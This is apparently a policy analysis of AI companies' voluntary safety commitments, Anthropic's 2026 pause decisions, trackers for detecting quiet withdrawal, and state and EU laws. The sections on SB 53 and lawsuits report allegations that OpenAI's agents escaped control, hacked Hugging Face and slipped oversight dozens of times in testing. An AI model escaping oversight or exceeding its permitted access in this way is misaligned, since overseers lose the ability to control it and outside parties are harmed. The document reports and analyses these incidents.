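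Google DeepMind revised its framework twice that year, recommending security levels for its capability thresholds in February and adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September. Two companies facing the same market and the same administration moved in opposite directions on closely related risks, which looks more like a disagreement about which dangers are severe than a joint retreat under pressure. Google DeepMind also had less to take back than Anthropic, because its framework had always left it free to choose its safeguards, and a framework that promises little can look stable for years.

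Williams and Freund feared that others would treat Anthropic's rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises, without adopting anything like Risk Reports in return. Since February 2026, several developers have made new promises about government testing before release and, in the White House Accord, about outside audits. Neither arrangement commits a company to stop if its safeguards fall short, so a developer could honour both while removing any promise to stop from its own framework.

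### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

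Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company might extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the delay used up a noticeable part of any lead. It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by pausing general release, because it had published the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier, and a company can keep using a model internally while customers wait for it.

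The 14-day wait probably slows research very little. If each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did, then using the old model during the wait loses them about 20% of 14 days, or a little under three days of work. With the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, they would lose 12 to 18 days. Even a short wait is useful because it gives the company time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before using it to help build the next one.

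The reasons for the delay are uncertain. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But Anthropic had just declared its research threshold met, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported early that month that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could better afford a delay.

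Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market next opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly with rumours circulating about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking, but it suggests that a modest delay need not frighten shareholders.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and moved on to later stages of development, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders don't know the original schedule, so they can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that if the pause were fake, someone inside the company would probably speak out. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Those evaluators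 may be able to say whether the pause changed anything.

There is little evidence that OpenAI has done anything comparable. RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about the same amount that autumn, but gave no source, and a forced slowdown would be weaker evidence of restraint than a voluntary one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI "Also Wants to Pace", but a company can want the whole industry to slow down without slowing down itself.

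### Can discretion replace a commitment?

In November, Anthropic judged that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next generation of models and postponed training until they improved, which is roughly what its old policy would have required. Williams and Freund had thought such a pause unlikely even while the old policy's promise was in force. In nearly two and a half years, that policy led the company to build ASL-3 safeguards but led to no known pause of this kind.

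The remaining promises in the appendix probably didn't require the delay. Anthropic may be close to a "highly capable" model, since it has declared its research threshold met. But the promises would require a delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei says the American companies are usually within months of one another. One advantage of using discretion instead of a rule is that the company could act on a general worry about its safeguards without first settling whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2.

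A company's actions are much harder for others to predict when it relies on discretion. Under an if-then commitment, competitors and governments know in advance what would make the company stop and what would let it start again. Anthropic's "higher standard" has no published pass mark, at least in Amodei's account of the delay, and the company will decide for itself in January whether it has met the standard. If it resumes training then, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had run out of patience.

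A prior commitment also matters most when restraint requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic chose to wait when it had plenty of money, faced criticism for moving too fast, and could limit the delay to six weeks. It might choose differently if a competitor released a much better model over the winter. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and its latest Roadmap plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Anthropic also published the standard its next model must meet before training, and let its outside evaluators report whether the model had met it, it would again have something close to the promise it gave up in February.

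## How can quiet withdrawal from an AI commitment be recognised?

The clearest sign of quiet withdrawal is a promise with a deadline that the company misses without explanation. A deleted web page is much weaker evidence, because companies reorganise their websites for many reasons and may still be doing what the page described. To notice either sign, an outsider has to know what the company was doing beforehand and check deliberately. Jiang and colleagues found no press coverage of any of the 320 corporate emissions targets that disappeared around 2020, and AI commitments are probably no easier to track.

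### What companies had shown by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Trump returned to office three weeks later, so the scores can serve as a baseline for the period of political pressure.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and had to supply a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no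 questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the commitments' vague wording.

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, the scores partly reflect the type of company. For example, a firm that mostly builds on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect.

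Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic mentioned an insider-threat programme. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes add up to 8 points out of 48, which is 17%.) Companies can easily defend secrecy about security, but that doesn't readily explain why they averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward works better if people know about it.

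The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which limits how well they can reveal a later retreat. If a company takes down a page that was the only evidence for three indicators, its score falls by ten points, even if nothing else at the company has changed. Another company could stop the work, leave its page up and keep its score. The eleven companies that scored zero on protecting weights have no baseline, so outsiders could not tell if they had weakened their security since.

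### The signs, from stronger to weaker

A sign of quiet withdrawal is strong if most companies that have withdrawn show it and few others do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has given up a particular promise. This number and those below are invented.

| Sign | Companies that withdrew and show it | Companies that kept the promise and show it | Chance of withdrawal, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
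| Deadline missed by a year | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Page removed | 30% | 15% | 33% |

The odds of withdrawal start at 1 to 4. The missed deadline is eight times as common among companies that withdrew as among those that did not, so it raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The removed page only doubles the odds. Two pages that disappear in the same website redesign count as one sign because they have the same cause.

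The best-documented missed deadline was set at Seoul, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by late 2025 and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The number without a full framework rises to eight if we include IBM and Samsung, whose documents fall short of one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

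Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair reason for its framework to differ from OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain why Mistral promised a framework and then published none. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers concluded that it was leaving the matter to government guidance. Neither company ever began honouring this promise, so neither has strictly stopped, but the result is the same for anyone relying on the Seoul commitments.

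A missing document is weaker evidence of withdrawal when the company set no deadline for publishing it. In the second version of its framework, Meta promised to publish a model spec, which describes how a company intends its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and to report how well its models follow it. The Future of Life Institute found no model spec for Meta's Muse Spark model in June 2026. The promise, as the institute quotes it, has no deadline, so Meta could still be working on it. That explanation will become less plausible if Meta releases several more models without one.

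When a company has promised a safety report with each new model, a missing report is one of the clearest signs of withdrawal, because the release date is public and the tests should already be finished. Reports can also appear on time but contain too little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and have agreed to share information with one another about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, without saying which companies had shared anything or what kind of information it was. There are good reasons to keep the vulnerabilities themselves secret, but an announcement this general might read the same even if a member had stopped sharing.

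Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI developers became less transparent about their models on average in 2025, after improving the year before. Washington turned against AI safety in the same year, but an industry average can't show which companies withdrew from a promise, or why.

Redefining a term just before it would bind a company is suspicious mainly because of the timing. Such a change matters if the old definition would have required the company to do something the new one doesn't. For example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated it, removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, though it did so openly.

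The absence of a safety team is harder to interpret. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments and has published a framework. But xAI did not answer the survey, and a company can spread its safety staff among product teams or keep a safety team that has no authority. The baseline offers little to compare against, because Wang and colleagues gave only Google and Inflection credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, and not OpenAI, which had the best total score.

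A deleted phrase is weak evidence of withdrawal unless the company's conduct also changes. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Google's deletion of its weapons pledge was part of this shift. The new partnerships are much better evidence of a retreat than the edited policies, because recognising a signed defence contract doesn't require comparing policy wording.

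### A pledge that ran out

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord against deceptive AI-generated election content. The Munich Security Conference lists it as *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, and its main weakness is that it covered only that year. A company could stop the work in 2025 without breaking its word, so recognising withdrawal depends on checking whether the signatories reported what they had done and whether they carried on afterwards.

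That December the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the companies for a progress statement by 16 January. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, replied the same day with a link to an update from October. Google described specific steps, such as restricting which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Amazon replied twelve days late, blaming unexpected staff absences. Its reply (Schrantz, 2025) described invisible watermarks for AI images and video, which could help expose a faked candidate, but did not mention elections, although the Brennan Center had asked about the election accord by name. Amazon may have thought the watermarks covered the subject, or may have had little else to report.

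The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix to its main brief, states that the center assumed the companies' claims were honest and did not check them against outside information. The ratings therefore depend partly on how well companies wrote their replies. The main brief, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), concluded that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight.

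Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) later asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections, which suggests that many had not publicly done so. Even so, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had announced plans to combat deepfakes and other misuse in the 2026 midterm elections, building on what companies had promised in 2024. An expired pledge is therefore poor evidence that the practice has ended, although the company is then free to end it without telling anyone.

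### The outside trackers

METR mostly records whether a framework exists and what it contains. Its *Published company policies* keeps dated versions of policies, including all nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, so anyone can compare the wording. METR says that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

A tracker run by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's later list counts Meta and xAI as having published frameworks. The two trackers don't really contradict each other, because the Midas Project looked earlier and set a higher standard, but they give quite different impressions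 of how Meta had behaved.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the quality of the text in twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by at least one competitor would score 51%, almost three times the median. Low scores make withdrawal harder to detect, because a thin framework contains few specific promises that a company could be caught abandoning.

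The broadest tracker is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Signed, not published |
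| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Signed, not published |

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, at least, announced its revision.

A company can get a lower grade without having broken a promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they lose many of their marks for not doing things they never agreed to do. The institute also added two indicators to this edition, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. I'd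 trust the index's factual entries, such as whether a framework exists, more than its letter grades.

Its survey may be more useful than the grades for spotting withdrawal, since it covers information that companies don't publish. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Five of the nine companies responded. But the answers are self-reported, and the index's claim that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice relies on them.

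### The missing page at Anthropic

Anthropic's website provides a good test, because the company removed a commitment, explained itself and later put the commitment back.

After agreeing to the White House commitments, Anthropic launched an online hub for tracking its voluntary promises, which numbered 72 according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. In early March 2025, about six weeks after Trump took office, the Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments were no longer on the hub. The missing commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. A separate set of promises on AI-generated sexual images, also made under Biden, was still there.

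Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly, "This isn't a change in substance," and said the company was working on a fix. He said Anthropic still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By 28 August, Anthropic was listing the commitments again, fourth of eight sets.

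At least three explanations fit the deletion.

- Anthropic wanted to look less attached to a Biden programme. The timing fits, and so does the subject, because the new administration was hostile to work on AI bias. The surviving promises on sexual images count against a general purge of anything from the Biden years, though few politicians would object to those.
- Somebody dropped the entry while tidying up overlapping promises. The hub groups its contents by theme, and under each theme it names the related commitments. Even after the 2023 commitments returned to the main list, none of the themes named them. But Anthropic was already grouping its promises by theme in November 2024, so the grouping alone can't explain why the entry vanished months later.
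- Anthropic thought the commitments had lapsed with the administration that requested them. Clark's statement rules this out as the company's official position, but not as a mistake by whoever edited the page.

The restoration is weak evidence of whether the company removed the entry by mistake or hoped nobody would notice, because it would have restored the entry in either case.

Anthropic's later reports are better evidence. In August 2025 it reported studying discriminatory outputs from its models and sharing information with other developers, the two kinds of work that the deleted promises covered. It still reported both in the hub's latest version, in July 2026 (Anthropic). The account is Anthropic's own, but a company that had secretly abandoned this work would be unlikely to keep advertising it. On balance, Anthropic seems to have changed a web page, perhaps out of political caution,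 without withdrawing from the commitments.

Anthropic's internal records could settle the matter. The page's editing history would show whether the entry disappeared alone or along with unrelated material, and any instructions to the editor would show why. Staffing and budget records for bias research from before and after March 2025 would show whether the work shrank. An outside auditor could check these records in a few days if Anthropic allowed it.

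### False alarms

Even a careful reader could easily mistake a change on the same website for a retreat. In August 2025 Anthropic included election integrity in a list of its research topics. By July 2026 it had dropped elections from that list and added "political evenhandedness". The newer page still has a section on elections further down, with new tests of whether Claude searches the web for up-to-date voting information. Someone who compared only the two lists might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had given up its work on elections to please the administration.

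Promises can also move into documents that a company writes to comply with the law. In 2025 Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy had capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later, the company described the policy's weapons thresholds as covering only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons were covered in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulations. Zhu's count of weakened commitments includes some that moved to another document, so part of that total may be equally harmless. Finding out requires reading the second document and checking whether its requirements are as strict as the old ones.

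Watermarking is a similar case. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to explore the technology with industry and academia. In 2026 it described that work in the past tense and wrote that it was preparing to comply with applicable laws by their deadlines. The White House commitments run only until regulation covers much the same issues, so a company that let one lapse at that point would be keeping to the original terms. But a law on watermarks would not release a company from its promise to research bias.

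False alarms become a bigger problem as trackers watch more promises. Suppose each of the nine companies in the index had 72 promises, as Anthropic's hub did at its launch, for a total of 648. If 2% of them disappeared from view each year for innocent reasons, a tracker would raise 13 false alarms. If companies abandoned another 1% and half of those withdrawals left a visible trace, the tracker would raise about three true alarms and miss about three withdrawals. Only about one alarm in five would be real, which is a good reason to ask a company before accusing it and to watch promises with dates most closely.

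## Does regulation make voluntary commitments last?

Law protects a voluntary commitment best when it sets a minimum that every company must meet, and most AI laws so far don't. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides how demanding its framework is and can rewrite it. EU law does set a minimum, but regulators have been able to enforce it only since August 2026. Several recent laws also weakened at least as quickly as the pledges did.

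### Four things a law can do to a promise

| What the law does | What a company must do | Can the company weaken its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens to regulate | Nothing yet | Yes, but this may make a law more likely |
| Requires a published policy | Write a policy and publish it | Yes, if it publishes the new version |
| Requires obedience to that policy | Do what its current policy says | Yes, if it changes the policy before departing from it |
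| Sets a minimum standard | Meet the standard, whatever its policy says | Only down to the minimum |

Suppose a company promises to let outsiders test each new model for four weeks. If the law requires it to publish its policy, the promise is public. If the law also requires it to follow the policy, the state can fine it for ending the tests after two weeks. Neither duty prevents the company from cutting the testing period in its policy to two weeks for the next model, but a legal minimum of three weeks would.

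### Promising in order to avoid a law

Companies may regulate themselves to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want less pollution must bear the cost of organising to get a law passed, and companies cut pollution just enough that organising isn't worth that cost. They also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where the threat of a law was presumably greater.

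Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost an AI company $100 million a year. The law has a 50% chance of passing if companies promise nothing and a 20% chance if they make credible promises. The promises then save the company $30 million a year on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on keeping them. If a new government cuts the chances to 10% without promises and 5% with them, the promises save only $5 million a year, and the company has a reason to drop the expensive ones. If the law is certain to pass anyway, the promises save nothing.

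The theory therefore predicts that commitments will weaken when the threat of regulation fades and return when the threat returns. Events since 2023 roughly fit this prediction. Companies made the White House commitments while governments were considering new laws, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after Washington had lost interest in regulating. The White House Accord followed a summer of alarming incidents. Kahn (2026) writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the Trump administration had presented all its measures as voluntary, but strongly implied that it would restrict product releases by companies that refused. In October the administration went further and ordered frontier companies to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately.

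This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. The federal threat faded in 2025 just as California and the EU were getting stricter, and competition is a good alternative explanation for Anthropic's decision. The incidents of 2026 also gave companies reasons besides regulation to be more careful.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework.

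The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents, and manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

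A company may weaken its framework without anyone's permission. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification," which the law doesn't define, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic openly explained why it removed its promise to pause, which would easily have met this requirement. The law would be more useful against the kind of change that Zhu found missing from Anthropic's account, because a company that doesn't disclose such a change breaks the law if the change is material.

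It can also be hard to establish whether a company is obeying its own framework, and a company can benefit from writing that framework unclearly. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

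OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over the summer, but California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack seems to have caused none of these.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for his 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm and to be able to shut their models down. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53, which replaced it, also lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

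There is a decent argument for letting companies choose their own precautions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad practices, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, while the government checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month testing deadline shows that a precise rule can be a poor one. But the government can check little if companies don't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and *Trust but Verify* says California needs to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents.

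### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

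The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law therefore lets a company lower its own standards, much as California's does, if it publishes the change and gives its reasons.

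New York has put more effort than California into setting up enforcement. Developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened registration in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November to enforce the law. It is not yet known how strictly the unit will enforce it.

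### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The act contains little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

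Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office, and sets criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. This is close to the promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic still sets its own criteria under the chapter, so the clause may not restrain it much unless the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its criteria are too loose.

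A company can revise its framework but must record what it changed and why. It could even leave the code. But unlike a bank that left a climate alliance, it would still have to comply with the act and demonstrate compliance another way, as Meta already must.

The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict market access since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

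| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must still reduce serious risks |
| Maximum penalty for a company with $20 billion in revenue | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |

The AI Office has far stronger powers than the American states but few people to use them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, the Chinese outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

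### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legally required Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise the voluntary policy without changing what the state can punish it for.

Making a promise binding gives a company a reason to promise less. A company lawyer who reads a draft that says "we will pause training if our security is inadequate" will ask who decides what is adequate, and what happens if a regulator disagrees. The safest option is to change "will pause" to "will consider pausing", or to move the sentence to a document with no legal force. A duty to obey one's own policy makes both changes more attractive, because it penalises companies only for breaking promises they made.

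Privacy policies are a precedent for enforcing companies' public commitments. From the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against American companies that broke their published privacy promises. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement. Enforcement made breaking a promise risky, but many companies' policies now reserve such broad rights to use people's data that the policies are hard to break.

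Keeping the voluntary scaling policy separate from the document the law requires may still be better than combining them. If every sentence in the scaling policy had legal force, Anthropic would probably cut its more ambitious safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. The law has also preserved some of what the voluntary policy lost, such as coverage of radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new Risk Reports contain much the same information as the reports that SB 53 and the EU code require. If Anthropic stopped publishing Risk Reports, regulators would presumably still receive much of that information, though the public might not.

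SB 53's fines are probably too small to make a company either keep an expensive promise or rewrite it in a panic. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover. Embarrassment and follow-on lawsuits may matter more.

### Lawsuits over broken promises

A company can also face legal action over a voluntary promise under laws that aren't specific to AI. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive the public. In mid-November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

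The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It says OpenAI learned of an attack lasting about two and a half days only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, in which it had served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

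No court has ruled on these allegations. If the deception claim succeeds, it will show that a company's safety assurances can have legal consequences even when no AI law covers the incident. But other companies may respond by saying less about safety. The nuisance claim doesn't have this drawback, because it depends on the danger to the public rather than on what OpenAI promised.

A coalition of consumer and online safety groups has also sued, asking a court on 12 November to halt further development at five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

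Investors can also use American securities law, which prohibits companies from misleading them about anything important, although judges often dismiss complaints about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously". In 2023 Deutsche Bank's fund business, DWS, agreed to pay the SEC $19 million over misleading claims about how it applied its ESG policies.

The rules are especially strict when a company first sells shares to the public. It can be liable for an important misstatement in its offering documents even if it didn't mean to deceive, and it can't rely on the usual legal protection for forecasts. Anthropic told securities regulators that it had reached its AI research threshold nine days before it first sold shares to the public. It may have disclosed this partly for fear of a lawsuit, but its voluntary policy also gave it a reason to.

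Strict liability would avoid the incentive to promise less, because a company would have to pay for the harm it caused regardless of what it had promised or how careful it had been. Kahn compares this to owning a tiger, since in many places the owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. He also warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage companies from releasing open models, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A company might also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which would weaken the deterrent in the cases where safety frameworks are supposed to help most.

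### Laws give way too

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with federal law. It argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies, and that states should not regulate AI development at all because it crosses state borders and affects national security.

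SB 53 regulates AI development, so it might not survive such a statute. The case against OpenAI might, because the White House proposal would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. None of these efforts had displaced SB 53 by November 2026, and its supporters can point out that state laws exist largely because Congress hasn't passed a federal one.

The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as systems that help decide whom to hire, will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The delay didn't apply to frontier developers' duties. Governments were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 members had notified the Commission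 of a required point of contact.

The EU cut its sustainability reporting rules even more sharply. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023, was meant to make about 50,000 companies report on their environmental and social effects. In April 2025 the EU delayed the start for most of them by two years. In December its negotiators agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The Commission's first proposal would have exempted about 80% of companies, and the final turnover threshold was much higher than the one in that proposal.

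In October 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires large companies to disclose their emissions, and SB 261 requires them to disclose their financial risks from climate change. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak about a controversial subject. A district judge refused to suspend the laws in August 2025, but that November a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while it considered the case. It allowed SB 253 to go ahead. An AI company could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk, although a state would have a strong reply if the company's own products created the risk.

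These cases make it possible to compare laws with pledges, at least roughly.

| Commitment | Began | First major weakening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | August 2024 | Delayed by July 2026 | Under 2 years |
| California's SB 261 | October 2023 | Blocked in November 2025 | 2 years, 1 month |
| EU sustainability reporting | January 2023 | Delayed in April 2025 | 2 years, 3 months |
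| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Exception widened in October 2024; promise dropped in February 2026 | 1 year, 1 month; 2 years, 5 months |
| Banking alliance's 1.5°C goal | April 2021 | Loosened in April 2025 | 4 years |
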